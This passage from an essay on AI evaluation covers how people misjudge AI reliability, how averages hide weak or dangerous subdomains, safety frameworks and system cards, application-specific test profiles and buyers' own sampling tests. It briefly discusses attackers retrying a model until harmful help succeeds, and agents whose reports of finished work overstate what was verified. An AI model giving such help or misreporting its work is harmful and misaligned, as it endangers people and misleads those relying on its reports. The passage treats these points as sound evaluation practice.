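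Vafa and colleagues report a weighted score instead of a plain error rate, so it is harder to say how often people are wrong. The score gives more weight to a model's wrong answers as the confidence a user would require before relying on the model rises. GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models (0.569) at a required confidence of 50%, but the lowest (0.379) at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

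The evidence for that reversal is thin. At 99%, the best score was only 0.013 above GPT-4's, each score used just 500 pairs of questions, and a program estimated the beliefs. GPT-4's lead at 50% may also come mostly from its higher accuracy, since people who tend to expect success will be right more often about a stronger model. The absolute scores are more informative. At 99%, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means people gave GPT-4 on average a little over a 60% chance of success on questions it failed. The figure was about the same for the weaker models.

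*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why broad claims may mislead people more about AI than about other people. The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated the score of another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched these other people and the AI systems for accuracy in each topic, so both groups' accuracy varied across topics by about the same amount.

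Participants nevertheless expected the AI's abilities to vary much less across topics than a person's. Those who saw the true scores after every set learned that the AI had stronger and weaker topics, but after all 16 sets their estimates were still too close to its overall average. A reader with the same expectation will probably take "good at science" to mean about equally good at every part of science.

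People may also assume that what is hard for them is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that participants used human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's results on mathematics tasks even where the two were unrelated. A failure on a task that people find easy can then make them give up on a tool that does well overall.

A newer experiment found little sign of such a penalty. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors among them. The errors were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on more diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 25 cents after errors on hard diagrams and 23 cents after errors on easy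 ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but the drop was smaller than it should have been. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants were simply maximising expected winnings, these bids imply that they expected the tool to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, while it had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Caution may explain some of this, as may having to write the tool's instructions themselves. Average bids also can't show whether participants learned which diagrams the tool gets wrong, which they would need to know to delegate well.

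### One weak part or one strong part

The claim that a model is reliable with customer emails is false if the model handles even one important kind of email badly. Likewise, the claim that a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack is false if it is good at even one kind of help.

| Field | Success in nine parts | Success in the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 98% | 40% | 92.2% |
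| Harmful tasks | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |

Both claims are false despite the reassuring averages, because a claim of reliability depends on the lowest score that matters and a claim of safety depends on the highest.

Luck is a bigger problem when an evaluator looks for extreme scores. If a model's true success rate is 90% in all of 20 parts, and the evaluator tests ten items in each, there is a 77% chance that at least one part will score 70% or lower. The break-even number of items doesn't solve this problem, because it is a guide to the average error over many parts. An evaluator who finds an extreme score should test that part again with new items. If the score suggests a dangerous ability, it is also sensible to be cautious until the new results are in, since missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

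The importance of repeated attempts also depends on the decision. The first-attempt success rate matters for a customer who gets one answer, but an attacker may be able to try many times. With a 2% chance of success each time, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the attacker can retry with little effort or risk and can recognise a success.

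How a domain is divided matters, as well as how finely. A model that can do only one of an attack's five steps can't carry out the attack alone, but it could still be dangerous to release if that step is the one that stops most would-be attackers. Evaluators therefore need categories that follow the ways harm could happen, including which steps people could do without the model. Dividing by academic subject may put the crucial step in the same category as many harmless questions.

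AI developers make these judgements under safety frameworks, which typically name dangerous domains and set the levels of ability that require stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of high-risk domains where the same knowledge has good and harmful uses. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in these domains. Anyone making a claim about the model's cyber abilities therefore has to specify the version.

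The card reports cyber results by named test, which gives readers more detail than a single figure for the whole domain. But readers can't tell from a test's name which attacks a high-scoring model would make possible. Working that out requires a further argument about who would use the model and what else they would need.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models were about as harmless overall as earlier ones but did worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The decline does not fit one of Gans's simplifying assumptions, that a new version is never worse at any task.

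### Profiles for particular applications

Instead of dividing a field more finely, evaluators can test a model inside the application where someone wants to use it. The method that Grynets and colleagues published in October 2026 does this in eight steps, which run from defining the application to choosing a model and monitoring its profile. They have built three small but complete applications:

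- an agent that moves databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL
- a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documentation
- an agent that handles support work in email and office software

Each application has its own data, grading program and measures. The chatbot, for example, adds measures of how well a model finds and cites documents, and the support agent adds measures of how it uses tools. The results go into a growing table of models and measures, where many cells stay empty. An engineer can then look up how a model did in a similar application, and at what cost, instead of relying on a general score for "coding" or "reasoning".

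Under this method, evaluators put a lot of effort into checking the test. When a result looks wrong, they look for a fault in the measuring equipment before looking for one in the model. They also run an agent that does nothing, to check whether the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour. These checks are worthwhile because automatic graders can be unstable. In the migration tests, a language model that judged whether converted code kept its meaning changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with randomness set to zero.

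For the support agent, the evaluators counted changes in the connected systems instead of trusting the agent's report that it had finished. The average number of changes per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across the software frameworks that ran them. In the migration tests, they checked 216 converted units against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. Some of the other 108 may have been correct, but a company that counted every unit reported as finished would have overestimated the success rate.

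The researchers all work for EPAM and chose applications that matter to the company. They call the evidence preliminary, and some comparisons use a single run. A profile from one database migration may poorly predict performance on another with older code or more unusual data. An application is narrower than "software" but contains different tasks, so anyone using the method still needs to find out how much results vary among them.

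### A buyer's own test

A buyer can do something similar on a small scale, as many users already do informally. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants tested an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious to learn when to rely on it. Such tests are easy and safe, but if what is hard for the AI differs from what is hard for people, success on obvious moves may be weak evidence of how it will do on harder ones.

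A random sample of the buyer's recent tasks is better. It reflects the buyer's mix of easy and hard work, so the average doesn't need the kind of correction Gans describes. Even a modest sample is useful.

| Tasks in the sample | Margin of error at 80% success | Highest plausible failure rate if there are no failures | Chance of including no task of a kind that makes up 5% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
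| 30 | ±14 points | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | ±5 points | 1% | almost none |

The second and third columns use a 95% confidence level. Thirty tasks are enough to rule out a model that fails half the time, but too few to show that a model can safely work unsupervised where one failure in fifty would be too many. A sample of 100 tasks will almost certainly include at least one of a kind that makes up 5% of the work, but probably only about five. If mistakes on that kind of task are expensive, the buyer should add more such tasks and report their results separately, so that they don't distort the average.

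To compare two models, the buyer should give both the same tasks and count how many each solves that the other doesn't. Suppose that out of 50 tasks, one model alone solves ten and the other alone solves two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The other 38 tasks, which both solve or both fail, give no reason to prefer either model.

Models should be tested on the task itself, not on a similar one that is easier to test. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models predict facts about individual cases without giving them examples. Performance varied widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and broad subject expertise didn't explain the differences. Success at predicting facts that a researcher could check often didn't carry over to the fact the researcher wanted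 to know. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task, based on its description, were also fairly unreliable.

Grading should also fit the decision. The email company needs to know whether each reply would have cost it 40 dollars, and a general rating of writing quality doesn't measure that. It should keep the tasks and grading rules, and repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the mix of emails changes.
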